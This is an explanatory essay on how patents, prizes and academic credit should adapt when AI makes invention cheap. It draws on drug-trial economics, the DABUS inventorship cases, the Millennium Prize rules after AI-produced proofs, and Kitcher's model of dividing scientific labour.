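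*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) provides the most informative evidence about drugs. The patent term is nominally the same for every drug, but companies usually file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years of protection. Trials take longer when patients live longer, because researchers have to wait to see who survives. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took about three years, while one for early prostate cancer took about eighteen. Across cancers, there were nearly twice as many trials for patients whose disease had spread as for patients with localised disease. About 10 percent of patients whose disease has spread survive five years, compared with about 70 percent of those with localised disease. The tilt towards short trials was stronger in privately funded research than in publicly funded research. Budish and colleagues estimated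 that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost around 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

This doesn't quite show that patents are the cause, because managers who care too much about quick results would also avoid long trials. Budish and colleagues treat such short-termism as a second possible explanation. The result still matters for AI, which may find a molecule quickly but can't shorten the wait to see how long early-stage patients survive. The best hope of a shorter trial is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as a blood test that reliably predicts survival.

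In the running example, a drug that costs 85 in total needs 8.5 years on the market to break even. If its trials use up eight years of the patent, it has twelve left and makes a profit. If they use up fifteen, it has five left and earns only 50, so no company will develop it. A twenty-year patent can therefore be far too long for an invention that is ready to sell and too short for a drug that still needs long trials.

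Patents can also hold back the research that builds on an invention, which would add to the 4 a year. For human genes, at least, this effect seems to depend on the form of protection. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes it partly a matter of luck whether a gene is patented. Neither method showed an important effect on later research or products. Patents make public what they protect, whereas the company Celera used contracts to restrict access to its gene data. Williams had earlier found that those contracts reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

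### The human-inventor rule

The law currently restricts patents on AI's inventions by requiring a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this requirement around the world with DABUS, an AI system he had built. According to Thaler, DABUS devised a flashing emergency beacon and a food container with a fractal surface without his help, so he named it as the inventor and claimed the patents as its owner.

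Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and lost almost everywhere. An American appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. A judge in Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor, but the appeal court reversed the decision. *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026), a survey by the American law firm Brooks Kushman, lists fifteen jurisdictions that exclude AI inventors, including China, Japan and the European Patent Office. Canada refused Thaler's application in June 2025. South Africa issued a patent without examining the substance of the application.

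The rule excludes fewer applications than these defeats suggest. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler's application proceed in a version that named him as the inventor and said he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Thaler told R&D World that nobody had asked him whether this was correct, and that DABUS "is not a prompting system". A Swiss court indicated in 2025 that a person could qualify as an inventor by supplying training data, shaping the AI's processing and recognising that the result was patentable. In a later British case, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the court accepted that Thaler would probably have met no objection if he had named himself as the inventor and not mentioned the AI.

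Under the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), an inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A general goal or research plan is not enough. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment, however sophisticated it is.

It isn't clear how this applies to the chemist from the previous section, who describes the compound she wants and leaves the system to find it. She starts the run with only a goal, and she has a definite idea of the compound only when she reads the output, after the system has produced it. The guidance allows inventors to use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", so she may well qualify as an inventor, but it doesn't specify when reading an answer becomes conceiving it.

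In practice the question seldom comes up, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) note that the 2024 and 2025 guidance rests on the same court decisions. The administration changed between them, and the new one wants examiners to lean more towards granting patents. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), an American law review article, calls the treatment of AI as a mere tool a legal fiction that may soon be untenable. It proposes letting the owner of an invention file for a patent without naming an inventor.

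Under the effort rationale, the rule uses the wrong test. It sorts inventions by who had the idea, but the rationale depends on what the invention cost and whether it would have appeared anyway. The chemist can get twenty years of protection for an afternoon's run, while a company that spends heavily on testing a molecule from a fully autonomous system may get none. The rule may have other merits, such as protecting human claims on what machines produce, but it doesn't prevent windfalls.

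It also encourages people to hide what the AI did. Bayındır and Danaher cite John Koza, a pioneer of evolving programs by computer, who has suggested that he and his team obtained patents by naming themselves as inventors of things a machine had created. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, point out that most countries don't require applicants to disclose how they made an invention. An AI system also can't go to court over being left off an application, as a human colleague could.

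But a competitor can, and a court may cancel a patent that names the wrong inventor. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that anyone valuing an AI-assisted invention should price in this doubt as a separate risk. Ownership could also be disputed. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) raises the possibility that the developer of a specialised drug-design model could count as a joint inventor, and so a co-owner, of a compound that a customer found with it.

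These risks matter most for the inventions that most need protection. Suppose the drug in the example has ten years left on its patent after trials, and earns 100 against costs of 85. If there is a one-in-five chance that a court cancels the patent at the start, and the drug then earns nothing above its production costs, expected income falls to 80 and the company drops the project. The same risk would hardly affect an inventor who spent only 5.

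### When everything becomes obvious

A patent office also refuses an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. American courts describe this imaginary person as someone of ordinary creativity, "not an automaton". De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that if people in the field ordinarily use AI, examiners will at some point have to assume that the imaginary person does too. More inventions would then be obvious.

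Comparing inventions with earlier work from more fields would raise the standard further. Examiners normally consider only work in the same field or on a closely related problem, because a human inventor would not have read everything. An AI system can search all of it, so combining a dental patent with a paper on ship hulls might be routine for the system even if it would take ingenuity from a person.

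Abbott, who wants patents for AI's inventions, has also warned where this could lead, in an article called *Everything Is Obvious*. *Patent law and the superintelligence of transhumanism* takes the argument to its end: technical problems stay as hard as they were while computing power grows, so the standard has to keep rising until no invention passes. Gill (2026), in *AI invention's patent paradox*, suggests that a milder version may be close, with many more inventions failing the test. (Gill's article appeared on the website of Sisvel, a patent-licensing company, which has an interest in the outcome.)

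The standard would rise for everyone. Someone who worked for years without AI and spent 100 could be refused a patent because a machine would have found the same thing for 5. That is hard on the inventor, but the effort rationale gives no reason to object if somebody really would have run the machine. There is a reason to object if nobody would have thought to give it that problem, because the public then loses the invention.

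Defining an ordinary AI system is also difficult. People accept that one engineer can have an insight that another with the same training would have missed. But if a company finds an invention with a model that all its competitors also rent, it is much harder to explain why they would not have found it too. The explanation may depend largely on the instructions, the data and the number of attempts, none of which the patent office normally sees.

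Up to a point, raising the standard is a sensible response to cheap invention, because it denies patents to inventions that no longer need them. But the standard measures only how hard the idea was to find. A molecule that any model could propose overnight would fail the test, and its developer would still have to spend the 80 on trials. Benjamin Roin made this argument about drugs in 2009, well before AI could design them. He argued that companies drop promising compounds when they can't get a secure patent, even though the reason for refusal is unrelated to the cost of testing.

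### Secrecy and mass filing

If patents become unavailable, inventors can keep their inventions secret. Bayındır and Danaher expect this to waste money, because several firms would pay to solve the same problem without knowing that one of them already had. AI makes this waste more likely but also smaller, since repeating an invention that costs 5 wastes little. Secrecy would do more harm when it hides the result of an expensive experiment. It works only for some inventions. A firm can hide an improved manufacturing process inside its factory, but a competitor can buy a drug and analyse it. If Moser's exhibits are a guide, weaker patents would shift research towards inventions that firms can hide.

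If patents remain easy to get, the more likely problem is too many of them. If an idea costs 5 to find and its patent earns 200 over its life, it is worthwhile for up to forty firms to run the same search, provided each has an equal chance of filing first. Forty firms would together spend 200 on an invention that one could have found for 5.

Writing the applications is also getting cheaper. Experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests, according to current and former Google and Meta lawyers cited in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Nobody has a good count of how many inventions AI is producing. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) covers patents on AI technology, not patents on what AI invents.

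The USPTO already faced a surge of applications in the 1990s, when new machines made it easy to read short fragments of DNA. Applicants filed on so many fragments that the office estimated a single examiner would need more than 90 years to get through them. The office successfully pressed for a stricter standard that required applicants to explain what the underlying gene did. Sharing work with foreign offices has not helped much so far. In the 2021 fiscal year, the USPTO received over 650,000 applications, of which 5,821 came through its main work-sharing programme. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect patent offices to use AI to search earlier work, but think the law will probably still require a human decision, so delays would grow.

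Large numbers of patents also cause problems after they are granted. A manufacturer may need permission from dozens of patent owners to sell one product, and some owners make no products and get their income from legal settlements. Owners of machines that invent could build patent portfolios so large that rivals stay out of the field.

A firm that wants to keep a field open could do the opposite and have AI generate and publish vast numbers of ideas, because an invention that is already public can't be patented. All Prior Art already does this. However, a published idea fully blocks a patent only if it explains how to make the invention work. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that whole areas of technology could end up without patents. That might be welcome in software, but in drug development it could mean that no one pays for trials of molecules on a list some stranger has published.

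### Shorter and graded patents

TRIPS, an international agreement on intellectual property, requires patents to last at least twenty years from filing. This is an obstacle to the obvious remedy for the 19.5 surplus years, a shorter patent for AI's inventions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also doubt that a separate category would work, because applicants would describe AI's inventions as human to avoid the worse deal. When the USPTO introduced an extra review for business methods in 2000, applicants reworded their applications to avoid it. They also expect lobbyists to ask for special categories of their own. A company should choose between pharmacologists and an AI system based on which does the job better, and unequal patent terms could distort that choice.

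They are more hopeful about an optional scheme. A patent office would certify that a machine reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions, then grant patents on its output without examining each one, apart from random checks. In exchange, these patents might be shorter, or the owner might have to license them on fair terms. An inventor whose product will be out of date in three years would probably choose this quicker, weaker patent, while one facing a decade of trials would probably wait for a stronger one. The scheme doesn't require anyone to prove what is or isn't AI. But the shorter term would still have to comply with TRIPS, and certification could make the flood of patents worse.

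Renewal fees are another way around the treaty, because an owner who stops paying them loses the patent early. But fees get rid of patents that earn little, and a windfall can be very profitable. In the example, the owner would keep paying any fee below 10 a year.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that if AI has made every promising molecule known or cheap to find, governments auction the right to develop each one, as they auction radio frequencies. They present this as a thought experiment, but its appeal is clear from the numbers. A twenty-year right to the drug would earn 200. Trials and marketing cost 80, so competing companies would bid up to 120 for the right, and the public would recover the windfall. High prices would still cause society a loss of 80 over the twenty years. If companies instead competed to accept the shortest term, the winning bid would be about eight years, and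 the loss would fall to 32.

Such a right would not have to be a patent, so the twenty-year minimum might not apply. It could also start when the drug is approved rather than when the patent application is filed, so that long trials would not use up the protected time. American drug law already contains a limited version of this. For five years after a new chemical drug is approved, or twelve for a new biological drug, competitors can't win approval by relying on the original company's trial data. This protection applies regardless of who invented the drug or how little effort it took.

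## Prizes

A prize can pay for an invention without the high prices that follow a patent. The drug in the previous section cost 85 to find, test and market, and each year of exclusive sales cost society 4. If a sponsor paid the developer slightly more than 85 and let any manufacturer sell the drug, patients could buy it at production cost from the first day. The sponsor would have to raise the money, but over twenty years society would avoid a loss of 80.

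The difficulty is choosing the sum. A prize of 60 would attract nobody, and a prize of 200 would leave the developer with a rent of 115. In 1983 the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts (grants for a specified piece of work) and showed that the best choice depends on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. If the sponsor knows as much as researchers do about an invention's cost and value, there is no reason to accept a patent's high prices. Patents do better when only researchers can tell that an idea is promising, because they can pursue it without convincing an official. Contracts let the sponsor limit the number of teams, whereas a prize may attract ten when two would be enough.

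With a prize, unlike a grant, the sponsor pays only for success and doesn't have to monitor the work. This prevents moral hazard, but entrants need their own money, and most will lose it.

In 1998 Michael Kremer proposed using an auction to set the size of a prize. The government invites firms to bid for a patent, which shows what they think it is worth. It then pays the inventor that amount plus a mark-up and lets everyone use the invention. The mark-up is added because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent, which gives firms a reason to bid seriously. As a historical example, Kremer cited the French government, which bought the rights to Louis Daguerre's photographic process in 1839 and made it public.

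Kremer's buyout removes the high price but not the rent. The auction bases the payment on what a patent would earn, not on what the invention cost, so the owner of an idea that an AI system finds for 5 could still receive 200 or more from public funds.

Recognition prizes can reward work that no sponsor could have specified in advance, because a committee awards them after the work's value is clear. Nobody could have announced a prize for discovering X-rays, for example, because nobody knew there was anything to discover. Theorems and laws of nature can't be patented, so the alternative is usually a grant, which a funder has to award before knowing the result. But an honour that might come twenty years later is a weak incentive to work harder today.

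### Farm machinery and the Fields Medal

The best historical evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held annual competitions for new farm equipment. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied its awards from 1839 to 1939. Prizes drew many more entrants and seem to have improved the patents that inventors took out in the same fields at the time. The effect was especially clear in the years when the society rotated prize categories on a fixed schedule, which suggests that it was not simply the result of offering prizes in fields that were already advancing. Brunt and colleagues also found that the prizes had not merely drawn inventors away from other work.

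Medals had more effect than money, so the amount of prize money is a poor guide to the strength of the incentive. This doesn't mean that entrants cared only about honour, since a manufacturer could presumably use a medal to sell ploughs.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the Fields Medal, a recognition prize that goes every four years to two to four mathematicians aged forty or under. They compared winners with contenders who had similar records. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, and afterwards the winners published less. Roughly half of the decline came from winners moving into unfamiliar subjects, where papers take longer.

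That decline may not be a loss, since a leading mathematician who explores a new field could be doing something more valuable than writing another paper in the old one. The argument that prizes encourage effort also depends on how hard the candidates, and thousands of others, worked in the hope of a medal. The comparison can't measure that because it starts with people who were already strong candidates.

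### The Millennium Prize rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation financed by the businessman Landon Clay, offered 1 million dollars for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. The institute runs these more like recognition prizes, although they look like inducement prizes because it stated the problems and the sum in advance.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) does not allow anyone to submit a solution directly. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, although the institute can relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. At least two years must then pass, and the world's mathematicians must generally accept the result. The institute looks for signs of acceptance in the articles, conferences and awards that follow. It then decides whether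 to appoint a committee of at least three members, including two experts in the area. The institute keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years and can refuse a prize without explanation, so the money is an uncertain reward for someone deciding whether to risk ten years of work for it.

The institute can divide a prize among several solvers or their heirs. It also considers whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior", and can name the people behind those insights in the citation or give them a share. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing.

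Partial solutions earn nothing. OpenAI's AI-generated construction of quantum Yang-Mills theory, announced in October 2026, settled half of one Millennium problem. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the other half, a proof that the theory has a positive "mass gap", is still open.

The institute has awarded only one of the seven prizes. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003. The institute announced his prize in 2010, but he turned it down. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Perelman had been working on Hamilton's approach since the 1990s, before the prize existed, so his proof did not result from the offer of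 a million dollars.

### Navier-Stokes and Riemann

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) described a proof in which a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion and a vortex spirals inward, its core shrinking as it spins faster, until the solution breaks down after a finite time. The proof covers the two of the institute's four versions of the problem in which smoothness fails.

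Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, took another 17. Dan Roberts, one of OpenAI's researchers, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, that the researchers acted "like a bumble bee", carrying ideas from one group of agents to another.

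OpenAI said only that the cost was in the millions of dollars. Daily Baltic, summarising an Estonian radio commentary, reported an estimate of at least 10 million for computing and electricity, ten times the prize. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI's system generated about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) across all the problems it tried. These would have cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier-Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or 6.5 million dollars at that price. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so its real cost could have been higher or lower.

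A prize may matter even to competitors who spend more than it pays. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spacecraft, and the 26 teams that competed reportedly spent about $100 million between them before one won in 2004. The stronger evidence that prize money was irrelevant to OpenAI is its statement that it did not intend to claim the money and that its goal was to report on the progress of its models.

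The prize may still have influenced OpenAI, which chose the Millennium problems because they were famous, and the million-dollar prizes had helped make them famous. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them, and it set its new model to work on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said. The reward that mattered was publicity, as it was with the medals for ploughs, but this time it went to a company with a model to promote.

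It is less clear how much OpenAI's spending added. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on closely related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had made a breakthrough on 15 August, and OpenAI believed they had solved Navier-Stokes too. If they had, or were about to, the millions OpenAI spent paid for a second proof and perhaps for getting a proof a few weeks sooner.

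If the institute ever considered an award, it would have to decide who deserved credit. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the mathematics forum Mathstodon, imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had led to the result, because the institute can't give it to an AI. The clause on earlier insights would allow this, but it covers only published work, so it would not help Buckmaster and Alpöge in the same way. They had kept their drafts in Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the drafts, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of Codex had helped to improve its models.

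On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He produced the proof in about six weeks with an unreleased version of Claude, and said he had supplied the initial strategy. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reported that the proof consists of around 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it the next day.

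The hypothesis is true beyond serious doubt, but the institute has no journal article to consider. The code would fill 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. Even if a journal published a shorter version tomorrow, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, discussed what AI might mean for the prizes with Brady Haran of the mathematics podcast Numberphile in early December. Bridson has also told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

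### What the prizes are for

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) that it had created the prizes to show the public that the frontier of mathematics is open and full of important problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest of them, and to recognise historic achievements. It also looked forward to the "struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann hypothesis.

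The institute described the purposes in nearly the same words in 2010, when it announced Perelman's prize, so it didn't invent them in response to AI. It is less clear whether the requirement of human understanding is new, because the 2018 rules don't mention it. They ask for general acceptance, which the institute now explains "flows from understanding". That was true until recently, because mathematicians accepted a long proof when enough experts had worked through it and could explain it. Lean can now establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. The institute has therefore made understanding an explicit requirement, although in 2018 it might not have thought of it as separate from acceptance.

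De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof which gives people no insight is not a proof at all. That seems too strong, since mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in their own work whether or not they call Alpöge's 17 million lines a proof. The argument works better as an explanation of why mathematicians wanted a proof.

The mathematician Terence Tao told The New York Times that the Millennium Prize Problems are "lighthouses" that attract human effort, and that the effort itself teaches people something. He said that having AI solve them is like having a machine lift the weights for you at the gym.

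Whether the effort rationale holds depends on what the output is. If it is a proof, it no longer depends on human effort, and the second premise fails. If it is human understanding, the premise still holds, because nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. In that case, the institute's million-dollar prize is misdirected, because it pays whoever solves the problem and not the people who later work out what the solution means.

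The prize money probably never drew out much effort. If a mathematician had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a Millennium problem in ten years of work, the million-dollar prize would be worth 1,000 dollars to them on average, or 100 dollars a year. Fame and a better job would matter far more, and a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have had both without the institute. Of the three purposes, only the second is about effort, and the institute could serve it by drawing attention to the problems and the people working on them.

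Other prizes fit the effort rationale much better. The Royal Agricultural Society wanted better machines and got more people to build them. A sponsor who offers a prize for a vaccine doesn't mind whether a person or an AI system designs it, as long as it works and nobody would have developed it without the prize. AI lowers the cost of the design, so the sponsor can offer less, but the prize may still have to cover the trials. The Millennium Prizes run into trouble because their sponsor also cared about how people got to the answer.

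### Changing the prize

If the institute wants mathematicians to understand the result, it could pay for explanation, perhaps by dividing the Riemann prize between Alpöge and whoever turns his code into an argument other mathematicians can follow. Someone will have to write a readable version anyway for a journal to publish it.

Perelman's proof is a somewhat encouraging precedent. His three preprints ran to fewer than seventy pages and left out many details, which several teams spent years filling in. John Morgan and Gang Tian's version appeared as a book in the institute's own series in 2007. The teams did this work without being promised a share of the million-dollar prize, so a prize for explanation might pay people for work they would have done anyway. But making 250,000 pages readable is a much larger job, and fewer people may volunteer for it.

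AI can also write explanations, which is fine if they work, so the institute should judge explanations by their effect on readers. It could ask mathematicians who had no part in the project to present the argument, answer questions about it, or use its ideas to prove something else. A contract might suit this better than a prize, because the institute already knows what it wants and can identify the experts who might do it. Under Wright's analysis, a sponsor has least need of a contest in those conditions. The institute could also pay for several explanations instead of rewarding only the first.

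Restricting the prize to people would fit Tao's comparison with a gym, where the point is for a person to do the lifting. The existing rules refer to "any person" and to solvers' heirs, which suggests that their drafters meant human beings, though a company can also be a person in law. Deciding which people qualify is harder. Alpöge supplied a strategy and worked intensely for six weeks, but Claude evidently did much of the work. A ban on AI would be difficult to enforce, because a finished proof doesn't show who or what had the ideas, and nobody can supervise a mathematician for ten years like a student in an exam.

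A ban also would not have kept OpenAI away from Navier-Stokes, because the company didn't want the money. A mathematician would still face the risk that an AI system solves the problem first, and the institute would then have to pay for a human solution to a problem AI had already solved. That could be worthwhile if the human solution was easier to understand, but then the prize should be for the explanation.

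The institute could also pay for computing instead of waiting for solutions. At the price Willison used, 1 million dollars buys 20 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what OpenAI's system generated for Navier-Stokes. The original 7 million dollar fund would pay for roughly one attempt on that scale. The institute would also have to pay for failures. OpenAI used more than half of its tokens, worth about 8.5 million dollars at the same price, on other problems, and announced no other Millennium solution that day.

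One traditional reason to prefer a prize is that the sponsor can't tell how much time a mathematician spent thinking. Computing removes this reason, because a computing company can supply an itemised bill. The sponsor still can't easily tell whether the person directing the agents used them well, so some moral hazard remains.

Prize money for the most famous problems would probably be a windfall, because OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will pay for work on those problems themselves. It could make more difference to a mathematician with a question that no company would bother to announce solving.

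## Academic credit

Anyone can use a published theorem for free, so mathematicians can't earn a living by selling them. Like other academics, they work largely for reputation. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why otherwise dignified scientists fight so hard over who discovered something first. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, he answered that scientists regard a discovery as the property of whoever made it first, and the prestige as the profit. That prestige may be a Nobel Prize, membership of an academy, or a result named after the discoverer. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David later called reputation the "currency" of academic science, in a passage that Gans and Murray (2015) quote in *Credit History*.

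In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David (2003) describes academic pay as a fixed salary plus a reward for results. The salary, usually tied to teaching, protects researchers against bad luck, because even a good attempt at a discovery often fails. A university can see whether someone turns up at the laboratory but not how hard they think, which is moral hazard again, so the rest of the reward has to depend on results. Unlike a second ton of coal, a second paper that repeats the first is worth much less, so the credit goes to whoever was first.

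Rewarding priority also gets results published, because nobody can claim a discovery without revealing it, and anyone who waits may lose the claim. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, discussed how well these rewards fit the custom of openness.

### Ten scientists and two methods

Credit may also affect how people approach a problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives a chemist better odds, so they all use it, and they "are still working on the problem". The community would have done better if a few of them had built models, even though they were right that the odds were worse. Geology benefited from a few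 such people in the 1920s and 1930s, when Alexander du Toit and others kept developing the theory of continental drift although physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent.

To find the best division of labour, Kitcher supposes that n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people improve the odds. Let p be 0.6 for the stronger method and 0.3 for the weaker one, let k be 0.5 for both, and assume, as Kitcher does for simplicity, that the two methods never both succeed. If ten scientists all use the stronger method, the chance of a solution is 59.6 percent. The tenth scientist adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to that chance, but would add almost twelve points as the only one using the weaker method.

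Suppose the first person to solve the problem gets credit worth 100, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be first.

| On the stronger method | On the weaker method | Chance of a solution | Expected credit per person, stronger | Expected credit per person, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 6.0 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 71.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 77.9% | 7.4 | 9.5 |
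| 7 | 3 | 81.5% | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 83.0% | 9.5 | 6.5 |

When all ten scientists use the stronger method, each expects 6.0, and the first to leave expects 11.8. A second gains by following, and so does a third, who goes from 7.4 to 7.8. A fourth would drop from 8.3 to 6.5, so stays. With seven on the stronger method and three on the other, the chance of a solution is 81.5 percent, close to the best possible 83 percent, even though none of them had to care about the community. According to the LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, Kitcher likewise concluded that people who want credit will take up neglected but plausible ideas more often than people who only want to be right.

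Michael Strevens developed this into an explanation of the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that the rule suits problems in which a second success adds little to the first. If universities rewarded talent or long hours instead, scientists would earn the same wherever they worked and would have less reason to leave a crowded line of research. Credit could therefore do more good than harm even if it never made anyone work harder, because it changes what they work on.

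### Who actually gets the credit

Credit doesn't always go to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider give the example of Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, which every course on the subject teaches under his name. James Sakoda had developed a more general version in his dissertation twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal as Schelling, one issue earlier. Schelling then wrote a popular book, and its readers associated the idea with him. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's famous proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found it again in 1964, when physicists were ready to hear about it, and got the credit.

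Rubin and Schneider modelled this with a network of 100 scientists, each of whom credits whichever discoverer they hear about first. A discoverer wins the prestige once two thirds of the network agree. They then set up contests between scientists from a long-established group and scientists from a group that had entered the field later. The two groups were equally able, but the established scientists won 42.3 percent of the contests, lost 16.7 percent and tied the rest. News of their work travelled faster because they had more connections. The advantage soon faded when the newcomers came to make up half the field, but it could last indefinitely when they made up only a tenth and people strongly preferred to associate with their own group.

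This affects which method scientists choose, because they respond to the credit they expect to receive. In the example, imagine that less well-known researchers expect only half the usual credit on the stronger method, because famous colleagues there would get the rest. They would keep switching to the weaker method past the best split, until five people were using each. The chance of a solution would fall only slightly, from 83.0 to 82.6 percent, though the unfairness to those researchers would be considerable. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon make a more general criticism, summarised on Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave quite differently if two of their main assumptions are slightly weakened. So the models are good evidence that credit *can* spread researchers across methods, but not that it does so efficiently.

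### When an AI system usually gets there first

Suppose an AI system beats the scientists to nine in ten of the solutions they would have found. Expected credit drops to about 0.8 per person on both methods. Because it falls by the same proportion on each, nobody has a new reason to change method, but everyone has less reason to work on the problem at all. If the scientists cared only about credit and each could earn 5 by doing something else, all ten would leave, since even one scientist working alone on the stronger method would expect only 2.4.

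How much society loses depends on whether the AI system would eventually solve the remaining tenth. Before it arrived, the scientists solved 81.5 problems in every hundred, and they would now be first to solve about eight. If the AI system would have solved those eight a few weeks later, the loss is a few weeks. If it would never have solved them, they stay unsolved. The ten scientists together give up 50 to work on each problem, so their effort is then worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about 610. But the credit for a solution would have to be worth about 640 to keep all ten of them, and a university can't create six times as much fame. It could raise salaries instead, but the moral hazard would remain.

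The result changes if scientists know in advance which problems the AI system will fail to solve, because they can work on those and still get full credit. The priority rule then steers them away from problems the AI system will solve, just as Strevens said it steers them away from crowded ones. Scientists are discouraged when they can't tell which problems are which, and AI makes that difficult. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that the same agents may fail on one problem and do remarkable work on the next, and that a failure is evidence only about that model on that date. Such evidence is little help to a doctoral student, who has to choose a topic that will still be worth credit in four years.

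An AI company also has less need to use credit to spread effort across methods. Kitcher compared the best division of labour with what a "philosopher-monarch" would order if scientists had to obey. A company with ten thousand agents is in roughly that position, because it can assign three thousand of them to the weaker method. It's less clear that the agents would pursue different ideas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of leading models from four companies whose errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8. Models that fail on the same questions may also overlook the same methods. If so, a stubborn human minority would be worth more than its share of solved problems suggests.

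Gusev and Bernal Neira ask readers to imagine that someone types "make progress on curing cancer", lets agents and automated laboratories run for three years, and gets a cure. Outside research, few people would ask who typed the prompt, and it would hardly matter that many scientists had lost the chance to make the discovery themselves. That seems right about the cure, but it leaves out what the scientists would have learned along the way, which someone may need to check the next result or decide what the agents should do next.

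### Novel and incremental projects

AI can also change what scientists choose to work on when it uses their results instead of competing with them. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) places questions along a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists choose how far from existing knowledge to work. A more distant question is more valuable because answering it extends knowledge further, but the answer is harder to find. AI then fills in the answers between known results. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100.

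Suppose, for illustration, that a scientist without AI would choose a question six steps from existing knowledge. If AI can only bridge a gap of one step, she ignores it. If it can bridge four, she may choose a question four steps out instead, because AI can then answer everything in between. If it can bridge eight, she chooses a question eight steps out. Moderately good AI can therefore make research less ambitious, while very good AI makes it more ambitious. Gans doesn't regard the less ambitious choice as a loss, since the scientist is making the best use of the tool.

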